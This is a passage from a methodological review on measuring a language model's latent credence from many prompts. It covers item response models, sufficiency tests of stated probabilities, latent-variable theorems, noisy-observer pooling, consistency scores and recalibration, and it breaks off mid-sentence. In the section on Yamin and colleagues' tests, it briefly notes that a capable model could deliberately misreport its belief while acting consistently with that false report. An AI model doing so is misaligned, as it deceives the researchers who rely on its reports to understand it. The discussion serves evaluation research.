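Here $\theta_i$ is the latent variable, a single number for each patient. The offset $\mu_j$ is the prompt's overall bias towards "yes" or "no", the loading $\lambda_j$ measures how much the answer changes with the latent variable, and $e_{ij}$ is random error. The credence-plus-error equation is the special case in which every offset is 0 and every loading is 1.

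The correlations between prompts can show that this model is wrong. If the researcher rescales the latent variable and the answers to each prompt to a variance of 1, the correlation between two prompts must equal the product of their loadings, so prompts with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should have a correlation of 0.72. Three loadings can usually reproduce three positive correlations exactly, so three prompts are a weak test. The test is stronger with sixteen prompts, because 16 loadings must then reproduce 120 correlations.

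Item response models do the same job for yes-or-no answers. In the two-parameter version, the probability of a "yes" is

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

The difficulty $b_j$ is the value of $\theta$ at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely. The discrimination $a_j$ sets how sharply the probability of "yes" changes around that point. In the table below, $\theta$ is the log-odds of a credence that the patient is ill. Two prompts ask whether to test the patient, and both have a difficulty corresponding to a credence of 0.20.

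| Probability of recommending a test | Credence 0.10 | Credence 0.20 | Credence 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination of 1 | 31% | 50% | 73% |
| Discrimination of 4 | 4% | 50% | 98% |

The model behaves almost as if it had a fixed threshold when discrimination is high, but its decision depends only loosely on the latent variable when discrimination is low.

Both kinds of model usually assume local independence, which means that the answers are independent once we hold the latent variable fixed. Suppose a language model says "yes" to each of two prompts 90% of the time for half of the patients and 10% of the time for the other half, and that the two answers are independent within each half. Over all patients, it says "yes" to both 41% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if the answers were independent overall. The latent variable, here the half a patient belongs to, accounts for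 the whole correlation.

Researchers who apply item response models to AI usually treat language models as the test-takers and benchmark questions as the items. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, did this with 192 models and eight safety benchmarks. A single factor fitted poorly and explained only 47% of the variance between models. Three factors explained 77%, and the researchers interpret them as refusal strictness, truthfulness and handling of context-dependent harm.

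To study credence, a researcher instead uses one language model and treats cases, such as patients, as the test-takers. The different prompts about each case are the indicators, and the latent variable describes the model's view of the case rather than the model's ability. This design also eases a shortage of data, because new cases are much easier to find than new models. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, point out that few models are available for some evaluations and that asking the same model again does not create a new test-taker.

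The formula does not fix the scale of the latent variable. Adding 1 to every $\theta_i$ and every $b_j$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and so does doubling both while halving every $a_j$. Takayama and Shimizu therefore impose two constraints, for example that a reference group's abilities have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 1. Such constraints are enough for comparing abilities but not for estimating credences, because a latent credence of 0.73 has to mean a probability of 73%.

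### Sixteen outputs about each case

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder put this design into practice. They tested nine models, from Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains:

- **Kidney disease:** whether a person in a US health survey has chronic kidney disease.
- **Werewolf:** whether a particular player in this game of hidden roles is a werewolf, given the transcript that another player could see.
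- **Social science:** which of two conditions in a survey experiment produced the higher average outcome.

Each model gave 16 outputs per case, reasoning before each one. Three were reports of likelihood: a numerical probability, a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a choice among five ranges of probability. The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions. One of these asked directly for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient, and the other 12 expressed each of four probability thresholds in three ways. For a threshold of 10%, one prompt told the model to screen if the probability of disease was at least 10%. Another stated that missing a sick patient is nine times as bad as screening a healthy one. A third offered a bet that gains 9 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 point otherwise. In all three, someone who wants the best expected result should switch from "no" to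 "yes" at a probability of 10%.

For the decisions, Smolin and Wilder used the two-parameter formula in a slightly different notation:

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{yes}) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z_i), \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

The latent credence $z_i$ lies between 0 and 1, $\beta_j$ is the discrimination, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely when the log-odds of $z_i$ equal $-\alpha_j/\beta_j$. Because $\beta_j$ must be positive, a higher credence always makes "yes" more likely. The rating and the choice of range follow a similar formula for ordered categories.

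The numerical probability fixes the scale. It follows a Beta distribution, a bell- or U-shaped curve on the interval from 0 to 1:

$$p_i \sim \text{Beta}\big(z_i\phi,\ (1-z_i)\phi\big)$$

The stated probabilities have mean $z_i$, the latent credence, and a larger $\phi$ brings them closer to it. With a latent credence of 0.2 and $\phi = 20$, the stated probability has a standard deviation of about 0.09. Setting the mean equal to $z_i$ is a stipulation, like the uniform target in contextual calibration. If all of a model's stated probabilities were too high compared with some inner credence, the estimates of $z_i$ would be too high as well.

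For each model and domain, they estimated the parameters on about 64% of the cases, used 16% to decide when to stop fitting, and tested on the rest, at most 100 cases. For each test case, they inferred the latent credence from some of the outputs and used it to predict the others. In one version, they predicted the 13 decisions from the three reports, and in the other, they predicted the reports from the decisions.

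The predictions were scored by concordance, which extends AUROC to outputs with more than two values; 0.5 is still chance. For the most capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variance in the held-out outputs. Weaker models scored much lower, and the ranking broadly followed general capability. When decisions were plotted against the inferred credence, the weaker models' decisions followed it only loosely and noisily, while the stronger models' decisions came closer to a threshold rule.

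These scores cover only the cases for which a model gave all 16 answers in a readable format. That was at least 95% of cases for most models, but for Llama 3.1 70B it was 63% in Werewolf and 80% in social science. Llama's scores may therefore describe the cases that were easier for it.

### One report, two dimensions

Smolin and Wilder also measured how much predictive performance a researcher loses by using only the stated probability. They estimated the latent credence both from that number alone and from all the outputs except the one to be predicted, then compared how far each estimate's concordance exceeded 0.5. If the concordances were 0.87 and 0.90, for example, the stated probability alone would recover 0.37/0.40, or 93%, of the predictive performance. The best models scored over 90% on this measure. For them, collecting 14 more outputs would add little to one direct question, at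 least for predicting their decisions.

The comparison somewhat favours the stated probability, because it is the only output that can take any value between 0 and 1, whereas each decision shows only whether the model's credence is above or below a threshold. Fourteen more probability reports, in different wordings, might add more than the decisions and ratings did.

Smolin and Wilder refitted all 27 combinations of model and domain with two hidden numbers for each case instead of one, and predicted each output from the other 15. Accuracy barely changed. It also barely changed when they kept one hidden number and replaced the straight line in the decision formula with a flexible rising curve.

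A second dimension improves the fit only if it varies from case to case. The test would therefore not detect a general reluctance to bet that was equal for all patients, because this would only change $\alpha_j$ for the betting prompts. All 16 prompts also concern the same event in each case, so the test does not show whether a model's credences in related events are consistent with each other.

### Predicting answers to unseen instructions

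In the tests so far, the researchers had seen the model respond to the same prompt about other cases, and had fitted $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ to those responses. Any steady statistical relationship would be enough for this to work. A credence should also support predictions about a prompt that the researcher has never tried. Smolin and Wilder therefore replaced the separate parameters with a formula that takes the threshold from the instruction itself:

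$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{yes}) = \alpha + \beta\big[\operatorname{logit}(z_i) - \operatorname{logit}(\tau_j)\big]$$

Here $\tau_j$ is the threshold that the instruction implies, and all the prompts share the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If $\alpha = 0$, $\beta = 2$ and the latent credence is 0.20, the formula gives an 84% chance of "yes" when the threshold is 10% and a 20% chance when it is 33.3%.

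The researchers fitted this formula to two of the three ways of stating a threshold and tested it on the third. They did the same with the three domains, and then combined the two kinds of transfer. For the most capable models, AUROC stayed close to 1 and the predictions explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variance. For weaker models, the predictions were much less accurate than when the researchers had examples of the same prompts.

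GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model in the comparison, switched decisions at a credence close to the instructed threshold in all three versions. Qwen3 32B's switching point was further from the threshold, and the smallest Gemma model's was further still. The weaker models' switching points also depended on how the prompt framed the choice, and these models often needed a higher credence to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision without one. For example, a model might recommend screening when a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, but decline a bet at nine-to-one odds that the same patient has the condition.

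Smolin and Wilder interpret such a model as having one degree of belief per case, which different prompts convert into actions on different scales. They add that these beliefs need not be probabilities. Averaging answers from prompts with different scales mixes the latent variable with the scales. For example, adding more betting prompts to the ensemble would lower the share of "yes" answers without changing the latent variable. Smolin and Wilder take no position on whether the higher thresholds for bets are irrational, since risk aversion could also produce them.

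### Does each run have its own credence?

Smolin and Wilder measured how much a model's credence depends on the line of thought it takes in a given run. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, without asking for a probability. They then continued each piece five times with a request for a probability, which gave 25 probabilities per case and 750 per model and domain. Typically, about half of the variance among the 25 probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

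A larger version of the experiment used 20 pieces of reasoning per case and collected all 16 outputs after each. Outputs that followed one piece of reasoning usually predicted other outputs from the same piece better than outputs from a different piece about the same case, sometimes substantially. Predictions across different pieces were still usually better than chance.

A statistical model with one hidden number can still fit data from separate runs, because variation specific to a single run looks like random error. The hidden number then represents what the runs have in common. A user who has watched a language model reason can better predict what it will do next from the probability it gives at that point in the conversation than from the hidden number.

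### Does the stated probability contain everything the model acts on?

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, an earlier paper co-written by Wilder, tests the stricter claim that a model's stated probability is the belief it acts on. Yamin and colleagues asked GPT-5 (with minimal and high reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout about patients in four medical datasets, covering heart disease, diabetes, fever and infants' crying. They sampled 200 patients per dataset and repeated each request five times. The model gave the probability that the patient had the condition in one conversation, and in a separate one it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out, or declined to decide.

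The main test uses the idea of sufficiency. If the model's decision depends on the patient only through its belief, then among patients for whom it has the same belief, the decision should give no further information about who is ill. If the model states 30% for two groups of patients and diagnoses only one group, the two groups should still be equally likely to be ill. If they aren't, the model used information that wasn't reflected in its stated probability.

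All 16 combinations of model and dataset failed this test. Yamin and colleagues measured the extra information in the decision with conditional mutual information, which is zero if the decision adds nothing. It ranged from 0.019 to 0.422, and every 95% interval lay above zero. Recalibrating the stated probabilities on known outcomes did not change the conclusion.

To measure the size of the failures, they predicted each patient's true condition first from the stated probability alone, then from the probability and the decision together. The table shows how much adding the decision reduced the mean squared error, averaged over the four datasets.

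| Model | Reduction in error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2% to 13.5% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3% to 8.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | −4.8% to 15.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1% to 24.3% |

The reductions also depended on the condition, averaging 16.3% for heart disease and 2.1% for fever. Some failures had no practical effect. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning failed on diabetes, for example, but adding the decision reduced the error by 0.00%.

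A failure of sufficiency counts against treating one stated number as the model's exact credence, but not against a latent credence that the number measures with error. Suppose a model's credence that a patient is ill is 0.1 for half of its patients and 0.3 for the other half, both correct, but it states 0.2 for everyone. It diagnoses only the patients with a credence of 0.3, so 30% of the patients it diagnoses are ill, compared with 10% of the others. The decision adds information to the stated number because it is another measurement of the same credence.

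Smolin and Wilder therefore repeated the test with the latent credence inferred from all 16 outputs. For the most capable models, the average remaining link between decision and outcome was below 5% of the share of cases in which the event was true. This failure is much smaller, but the credence was inferred partly from the decision being tested, which could hide some of the link.

Sufficiency alone is too easy to satisfy. Yamin and colleagues point out that an agent that picks its actions at random and reports random probabilities would pass, because its decisions carry no information about who is ill. They therefore also test whether actions move with the stated belief. As the probability of illness rises, the model's choices should shift towards actions that are more valuable when the patient is ill. The researcher does not need to know what the model values, because the test checks whether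 any set of values would make the shift consistent.

In nine of the 16 combinations, choices shifted in a consistent direction at every step, with a 95% interval above zero. In six the interval included zero, and in one, Llama on fever, choices moved in the wrong direction at some point. Yamin and colleagues prove that the behaviour of a model that passes both tests matches that of some roughly rational agent that believes the stated probabilities. They describe passing as closer to failing to refute the reported belief than to proving that the model holds it. The tests would not catch a capable model that deliberately misreported its belief and acted consistently with the false report.

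### A hidden number that fits anything

Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a single real number can encode any behaviour if the formulas that connect it to the answers are flexible enough. Suppes and Zanotti (1981), in *When Are Probabilistic Explanations Possible?*, proved a precise version of this for two-valued variables. A variable that makes the answers conditionally independent exists if and only if the answers have a joint probability distribution, meaning a probability for every combination of answers. A joint distribution may not exist when nobody can observe all the variables together, as in some quantum mechanics experiments, but a researcher who records a language model's answers to all the prompts for each case always has one.

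The proof constructs the latent variable from the answers themselves. With 13 yes-or-no prompts, there are 8,192 possible combinations of answers. We give each combination its own number, and the latent variable for a case is the number of the combination the model gave. Once we know that number, every answer is fixed, so the answers can't vary together and local independence holds exactly.

This works for any answers, including the results of coin tosses. Suppes and Zanotti say that the variable's artificial character severely limits its scientific interest. The number only encodes the answers already given, so it can't predict the answer to a new prompt. Local independence is therefore evidence of a credence only if the researcher restricts how the latent variable may affect the answers.

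Requiring the answers to rise with the latent variable is a strong restriction. If each of the 13 decisions had an exact threshold on one scale, the model could give at most 14 of the 8,192 possible combinations of answers, because its credence would have to fall below all the thresholds, between two neighbouring ones, or above them all. It could not, for example, accept a bet that gains 2 points and refuse one on the same event that gains 19. If the thresholds are imprecise, the other combinations can occur, but they should be less common.

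A common cause also becomes testable if we require symmetry between the answers. According to a theorem in *Causality and Symmetry*, two exchangeable answers can have a common cause that affects both equally if and only if their correlation is not negative. Answers are exchangeable when "yes" then "no" is as likely as "no" then "yes". The answers to two rewordings of a question could reasonably be treated as exchangeable, so a negative correlation between them would rule out such a cause.

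### What monotonicity rules out

Holland and Rosenbaum (1985), in *Conditional Association and Unidimensionality in Monotone Latent Variable Models*, showed that answers must be conditionally associated if they depend on one latent variable, tend to rise with it, and are independent of each other once its value is fixed (local independence). So no two answers can be negatively correlated, either across all cases or within any group of cases selected by the other answers. A "yes" to one prompt raises our estimate of the latent variable, which raises the chance of "yes" to the next, and selecting cases by the remaining answers doesn't reverse this.

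An invented example shows how the condition can expose a second dimension. Suppose a model's answers to prompts 1 and 3 depend only on whether it classifies a patient as ill, and its answers to prompts 2 and 4 only on whether it classifies the patient as frail. The two classifications are unrelated in these patients, and no two answers are negatively correlated across all of them. But patients with exactly one "yes" on prompts 3 and 4 have been classified as either ill or frail, but not both, so their answers to prompts 1 and 2 always disagree. No single number that makes "yes" more likely on all four prompts could produce this pattern.

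The full condition is hard to check. With 16 yes-or-no prompts there are 120 pairs of answers, and for each pair the other 14 answers can form 16,384 patterns, most of which would never occur among 500 cases. *A Test to Distinguish Monotone Homogeneity from Monotone Multifactor Models* (Ellis and Sijtsma, 2023) shows that several simpler checks cannot replace it. One is that no correlation is negative, and another is that each answer becomes more likely to be "yes" as the number of other "yes" answers rises. A test in which five questions measure one ability and five measure an unrelated one passes both. Ellis and Sijtsma's method compares two answers among cases with similar scores on the others, and the scores weight each of those other answers by how well it predicts the pair.

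Positive correlations among all of a model's answers to many prompts do not show that one number accounts for them. Smolin and Wilder's comparison with a two-dimensional model is a better test, since the two-dimensional model would predict better if a second quantity varied enough between cases. Testing for conditional association would also help, because it does not depend on the exact shape of the response formulas. However, it can only rule out a single latent variable, not establish one. Ellis and Junker found conditions that are both necessary and sufficient for a single latent variable, but one of them concerns what happens as the number of answers grows without limit.

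### A general factor without a general cause

Data that fit a one-factor model almost perfectly may still come from many separate causes. Charles Spearman argued in the early twentieth century that people's scores on different mental tests reflect one general ability. In a one-factor model, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings on the factor, so the columns of the correlation table are proportional to each other. Spearman called this pattern a hierarchy and took it as proof of a general factor.

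Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, produced the pattern with dice. He defined ten "tests", each scored by adding up a particular set of dice. Of the 145 dice, 109 counted towards one test each, and the other 36 counted towards between two and five tests. There was no general factor, because no die counted towards all ten tests.

The correlation between two tests depends on how many dice they share. If they use $n_1$ and $n_2$ dice and have $s$ in common, it is

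$$r = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n_1 n_2}}$$

Two of the tests had 20 and 21 dice and shared five, which gives a correlation of 0.244. Thomson arranged the overlaps so that the table of correlations looked like Spearman's hierarchy. The table differed from a perfect one-factor table by an average of 0.016 per correlation, and he calculated that telling the two apart would take more than 1,000 test-takers. He and some students then threw the 145 dice 36 times, to represent a class of 36 boys. On Spearman's criterion, where a value of 1 indicates a general factor, the results averaged 1.04.

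Thomson concluded that Spearman's calculations could not distinguish a general factor from overlapping group factors, not that general ability is a fiction. *A Gaggle of g's* recounts that he later developed the idea into a theory in which each test draws on a sample of many small, independent elements, or bonds, and that he called Spearman's factor "a mathematical, not a psychological phenomenon". *Measuring mental capacity* (2013) fits a modern version of this theory to data and finds it statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's model, although the two give very different accounts of how the brain works. Van Bork et al. describe the same difficulty in research on general factors of personality and mental illness.

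The theory is easy to apply to language models. Suppose a language model has learned 100 independent pieces of information that bear on whether a patient is ill, such as an association between age and kidney disease. Each piece pushes the answer up or down by a similar amount, and each prompt activates a random half of them. Any two prompts share about 25 of their 50 pieces, so the correlation between them is about 0.5. A one-factor model with a loading of 0.71 for every prompt fits these correlations, since 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. If each prompt activated 90 of the 100 pieces, two prompts would share about 81 and the correlation would be 0.9.

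In this example, no single stored number produces the answers. The average over many prompts still converges to a definite value, which reflects the total effect of all 100 pieces. It would also predict the answer to a new prompt well, because a new prompt would activate many of the same pieces. So predicting held-out answers accurately rules out the artificial variable in Suppes and Zanotti's proof, but not overlapping causes. Whether to call this total effect a credence depends on whether a fitted latent variable has to correspond to a real state of the model.

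Correlations can't separate the two theories, but a note on *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) suggests looking at expected scores instead. With one factor, the expected answers to all the prompts lie on a straight line as the latent variable changes from case to case. With more bonds than prompts, they can lie anywhere. This test suits language models better than people because a researcher can ask a model each prompt hundreds of times about the same case and average out the variation between runs. If the averaged answers still departed from the line, the one-number model would need an extra error for each combination of wording and case. The original credence-plus-error equation allows that kind of error, so it could fit those departures too.

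## Does pooling estimate the model's credence or the correct answer?

Smolin and Wilder judged their estimate of the model's latent credence by how well it predicted the model's other answers. Most research on prompt ensembles instead checks whether the pooled answer is right. The first check suits estimates of the model's credence in a claim, and the second suits estimates of the probability that the claim is true, given the model's answers.

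A weather forecaster might be 90% sure of rain on days when it rains only half the time. The forecaster's credence is 0.9, but anyone who knows this record should put the probability of rain on those days at 0.5. A forecaster is calibrated if these two numbers match at every level of credence.

### A misconception that ten prompts share

Suppose a researcher asks a model in ten wordings whether the colour red makes bulls angry, a common misconception. The probabilities it gives to "yes" are all close to 0.9 and average 0.90. An estimate of the model's credence should be 0.90, because the model appears to hold the misconception.

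Suppose the researcher also has 100 other popular beliefs about animals that the model rated near 0.9, and knows that only 30 of them are true. The researcher should then estimate the probability that red makes bulls angry at about 0.30. The ten answers alone could not show that 0.9 is too high, since they all agree. If the researcher instead used labeled general-knowledge claims, and 88% of those the model rated at 0.9 were true, the correction would lower the estimate only to 0.88.

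The fitting criterion settles which quantity a pooling rule estimates. Let $x$ be the model's answers to the ten prompts, $f$ the pooled estimate, and $T$ the target that the researcher wants $f$ to match. The expected squared error is

$$E\big[(f-T)^2 \mid x\big] = \big(f - E[T \mid x]\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(T \mid x)$$

The second term does not depend on $f$, so the best estimate is the average of the target. If the target is the outcome, 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, that average is the share of such claims that are true. If the target is the model's answer to an eleventh wording, it is the average of those answers. The table shows both criteria for the 100 beliefs about animals, assuming that the answers to the eleventh wording average 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.05.

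| Estimate | Mean squared error against the outcomes | Mean squared error against the eleventh wording |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.570 | 0.003 |
| 0.30 | 0.210 | 0.363 |

### Dawid and Skene's noisy observers

A researcher can also try to estimate the correct answer without labels. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, studied errors in patient records. Their method estimates how often each observer makes each kind of mistake, even when nobody knows the patient's true response.

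Stan's *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, a chapter in the guide to a statistical programming language, sets out the model in full. Each patient $i$ has a true category $z_i$, and category $k$ has a prevalence of $\pi_k$. Observer $j$ gives a patient of category $k$ the rating $y$ with probability $\theta_{j,k}(y)$. The probability of all the ratings for one patient is then

$$P(y_{i1}, \dots, y_{iJ}) = \sum_k \pi_k \prod_j \theta_{j,k}(y_{ij})$$

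The product encodes local independence, with the true category as the latent variable. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) therefore classes the model as naive Bayes. The fitting algorithm starts from a guess, then alternates between estimating each patient's category from the current error rates and updating the error rates from those categories.

The method can learn error rates without the truth because accurate observers agree with each other. Suppose two categories are equally common, each observer is equally accurate on both, and ratings are coded as +1 and −1. The average product of observers $j$ and $k$'s ratings is then $a_j a_k$, where $a_j = 2p_j - 1$ and $p_j$ is the share of observer $j$'s ratings that are right. Three observers give three such products, which are enough to solve for the three accuracies, except that observers who are all usually wrong would produce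 the same agreement as observers who are all usually right. Stan's documentation suggests a prior that favours observers who do better than chance.

This is the same pattern as in the one-factor model, with $a_j$ in place of the loadings. The method treats whatever makes the answers agree as the true category. When several doctors examine a patient, the obvious common cause of their agreement is the patient's condition, but when one language model answers ten prompts, it may be the model's own opinion.

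Suppose a model holds the right opinion on 80% of yes-or-no claims, half of which are true, and each prompt reports that opinion correctly 95% of the time. Each prompt is right about the claim 77% of the time. But the answers are independent given the model's opinion, not given the truth, so Dawid and Skene's method would estimate each prompt's accuracy at 95%. After ten "yes" answers, it would assign a probability close to 1 to "yes" being the true category. That is a good estimate of whether the model's opinion is "yes", but the probability that the claim is true is 0.80.

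### Prompts as voters for the true label

In 2022, two groups applied later versions of this approach, known as weak supervision, to language models. *Ask Me Anything* (Arora, Narayan et al., 2022) treated the model's answer to each prompt as a vote on the true label. The model first rewrote each input as a question, then answered it. For example, to check the statement "John went to the park" against a passage, it might write "Did John go to the park?" Varying the style of question and the demonstrations gave three to six prompts per task.

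They found that prompts share many of their errors. If two prompts are each right 60% of the time and err independently, both would be wrong on 25% of the questions that at least one gets wrong. The actual figure was about 40%. They therefore estimated both the accuracy of each prompt and the dependencies between prompts from their answers alone, without labels.

With this method, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J beat the published scores of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 15 of 20 tests. The table shows four of them.

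| Accuracy (%) | GPT-J, ordinary prompt | GPT-J, average question prompt | GPT-J, pooled | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB (does a statement follow from a text?) | 25.0 | 83.3 | 83.9 | 82.1 |
| RTE (the same kind of task) | 58.8 | 61.7 | 75.1 | 72.9 |
| SST (film reviews) | 64.9 | 94.5 | 95.7 | 95.6 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 66.5 | 64.9 | 67.2 | 77.5 |

On CB and SST, nearly all the improvement came from asking a better question, and pooling added about a point. Across 14 open models, reformatting alone raised average accuracy by 10.2 points. Pooling that modelled the prompts' accuracies and dependencies beat a majority vote by up to 8.7 points, and did worse on four tests, by at most 1 point.

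Smith, Fries and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models in the Loop*, moved further from repeated measurement by using prompts that asked different questions. To detect spam among YouTube comments, one prompt asked whether the comment tells the reader to do something, and another whether it mentions the writer's own channel. An expert decided in advance how to count each answer. For the first question, a "yes" was a vote for spam and a "no" was no vote. Smith and colleagues applied contextual calibration to each prompt, combined the votes without labels, and used the result to train a small classifier. They compared this classifier with one trained on the model's answers to a single direct question, such as "Is the following comment spam?"

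| Model | YouTube spam (accuracy, %), direct → pooled | Text-message spam (F1), direct → pooled | Married couples in news text (F1), direct → pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0++ | 58.7 → 92.0 | 83.2 → 91.8 | 41.5 → 62.9 |
| InstructGPT Curie | 52.8 → 77.7 | 0.0 → 65.7 | 49.6 → 41.0 |
| InstructGPT Babbage | 78.5 → 85.1 | 32.2 → 23.6 | 40.9 → 34.9 |
| InstructGPT Ada | 51.7 → 52.9 | 26.3 → 28.3 | 19.1 → 17.7 |

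The method improved every result for T0++ but lowered four of the nine for the InstructGPT models. Smith and colleagues write that large models "know more than they realize", because they can answer questions that bear on a task without being able to combine the answers. On YouTube, the pooled T0++ labels identified spam comments very well, but they are hard to interpret as an estimate of the model's credence that a comment is spam. The expert supplied the link between "asks the reader to do something" and "spam", and the pooled labels must often have contradicted the model's direct answers.

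### Choosing prompts by their accuracy

Even when all the prompts ask the same question, a researcher who selects them by accuracy moves the estimate towards the truth. Suppose that the model's credence in a claim is $c$, that prompt $k$ gives the probability $p_k = c + e_k$, and that the outcome is $y$. The prompt's expected Brier score is

$$E\big[(p_k-y)^2\big] = E\big[(c-y)^2\big] + E\big[e_k^2\big] + 2E\big[e_k(c-y)\big]$$

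The first term is the same for every prompt. A researcher who wants the model's credence should choose the prompt with the smallest $E[e_k^2]$. But when a prompt's errors tend to offset the model's mistakes, the last term is negative and lowers the prompt's Brier score.

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 in each of a set of claims, and that prompt A reports 0.9 while prompt B reports 0.5. A's squared error is 0.01 on a true claim and 0.81 on a false one, while B's is 0.25 on both. B therefore has the lower average error if more than 30% of the claims are false, although its report is always 0.4 away from the credence. Fitted weights and pooling rules can also move an estimate away from the credence. For example, Peng and colleagues' learned linear rule pooled two equal forecasts into a lower one that neither model had given.

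If the model is right on average and the prompts add only random noise, the last term is zero, and choosing by accuracy picks the least noisy prompt. For a competent model, the truth is therefore good evidence of what the model believes. Suppose a model holds the right opinion on 98% of the claims in some subject, and a prompt brings out its opinion correctly 90% of the time. If the prompt produces a false answer, the chance that the model really holds the false opinion is

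$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.9}{0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.98 \times 0.1} = 0.16$$

The more likely explanation is that the prompt misled the model. GPT-J's jump from 25% to 83% on CB may be an example, if the ordinary prompt hid what the model could work out from the text. But if a model has the right opinion on only 60% of claims, the same calculation gives 0.86, so a false answer probably does reflect the model's opinion.

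Overall competence in a subject is not enough for this argument, because a generally competent model is unreliable on misconceptions. If the model has the wrong opinion on half of the popular beliefs about animals, a false answer reflects its opinion 90% of the time. Choosing prompts for these claims by accuracy would hide the opinions that the researcher wants to measure.

Real models do have stable errors of this kind. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, compared a model's top answer to each question with 15 sampled answers. They called a wrong answer self-consistent if all 16 meant the same thing. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. A larger model's mistakes are therefore more likely to be ones it repeats. The samples for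 each question all used the same wording, so rewording the question might remove some of these errors.

Semantic entropy separated right answers from inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but its AUROC was only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent errors, where the model gives the same wrong answer each time. This was almost guaranteed, since semantic entropy is zero by definition for such errors. Adding a second model improved detection because different models rarely repeat the same mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error on a question, Llama 3.1 70B did the same only 9.6% of the time. A researcher who wants the right answer should therefore consult the second model, but Llama's answers are not evidence of Qwen's credence.

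More consistent models may even make more mistakes. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten frontier models to produce something with a given property and then judge whether it had that property. In a medical test, the models that agreed with themselves more often also reproduced more of the errors physicians had confirmed. The pattern holds between models, not between topics within one model, and ten models are a small sample.

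### Consistency across contexts as credibility

Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, propose to measure a model's credibility by testing whether its answers survive irrelevant changes of context. They put a sentence on the same topic before the question. For instance, "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career" precedes a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019. They collect 30 answers without added sentences and 30 with them. If $P$ is the distribution of answers to the original question and $P^{\mathcal{E}}$ is the average distribution over the added sentences, their score is

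$$C3 = 1 - \tilde D\big(P, P^{\mathcal{E}}\big)$$

where $\tilde D$ is a distance rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The table shows how well this score separated right answers from wrong ones, averaged over 16 models.

| AUROC | Stated confidence | Agreement among repeated answers | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic problems) | 0.532 | 0.861 | 0.917 |
| SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | 0.490 | 0.792 | 0.823 |
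| MMLU (school statistics) | 0.496 | 0.577 | 0.597 |

Wu and colleagues also report that C3 beats agreement among paraphrases. That comparison is doubtful because, on SVAMP, the AUROC for paraphrases is exactly 0.020 below the AUROC for repeated answers in all 16 models, and separate measurements would almost never produce such a constant gap.

C3 uses no labels, and Wu and colleagues present it as a way to tell whether an answer reflects the model's internal view. But it measures how little the answers change when sentences are added, not how confident the model is. A model that answers "yes" half of the time, with or without the added sentences, gets a C3 of 1, as does a model that always answers "yes". The averaging can also hide instability. If half of the added sentences raise the share of "yes" answers from 50% to 90% and the other half lower it to 10%, the average stays at 50% and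 C3 is still 1.

The validation, in contrast, tests C3 only against whether the answers are correct. Besides AUROC, Wu and colleagues report the expected calibration error, which treats a C3 of 0.9 as a prediction that the answer is right 90% of the time. C3 did better on both measures as the Llama and Mistral models grew larger. This somewhat supports the argument from competence, since stability is a better guide to correctness in stronger models.

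Wu and colleagues label some questions "biased" because models give stable but wrong answers to them, and suggest that common misconceptions may be the cause. Many of these questions are in school statistics. On such questions, an accurate estimate of the model's credence would give high confidence to a wrong answer, so a test based on correctness would count the estimate as a failure.

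## Do recalibrated probabilities still belong to the model?

A researcher who recalibrates a model's probabilities adjusts them using known outcomes. If the model gives an answer a probability of 0.95 and such answers are right 81% of the time, the researcher reports 0.81. The corrected number is the better forecast, but it may not be the model's own credence.

### Fitting a temperature to outcomes

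Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a constant $T$. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) explain in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that a researcher who has only the probabilities can get the same result by raising each one to the power $1/T$ and rescaling them to sum to 1. At a temperature of 2, this means taking square roots. Suppose a model gives the two answers to a yes-or-no question probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. Their square roots are 0.975 and 0.224, so the first answer's new probability is 0.975/(0.975 + 0.224) = 0.81. Its log-odds have halved, from 2.94 to 1.47.

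The researcher chooses $T$ by collecting questions with known answers and finding the temperature that gives the lowest average log score. If a model gave 100 answers a probability of 0.95 and 81 were right, the best temperature is almost exactly 2. If 95 were right, the best temperature is 1. If all 100 were right, the log score keeps improving as the temperature falls towards zero, where the model would be certain of every answer. Mattei and Loureiro warn that this can happen when the calibration set is too small.

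Platt scaling adds a constant. For a yes-or-no question,

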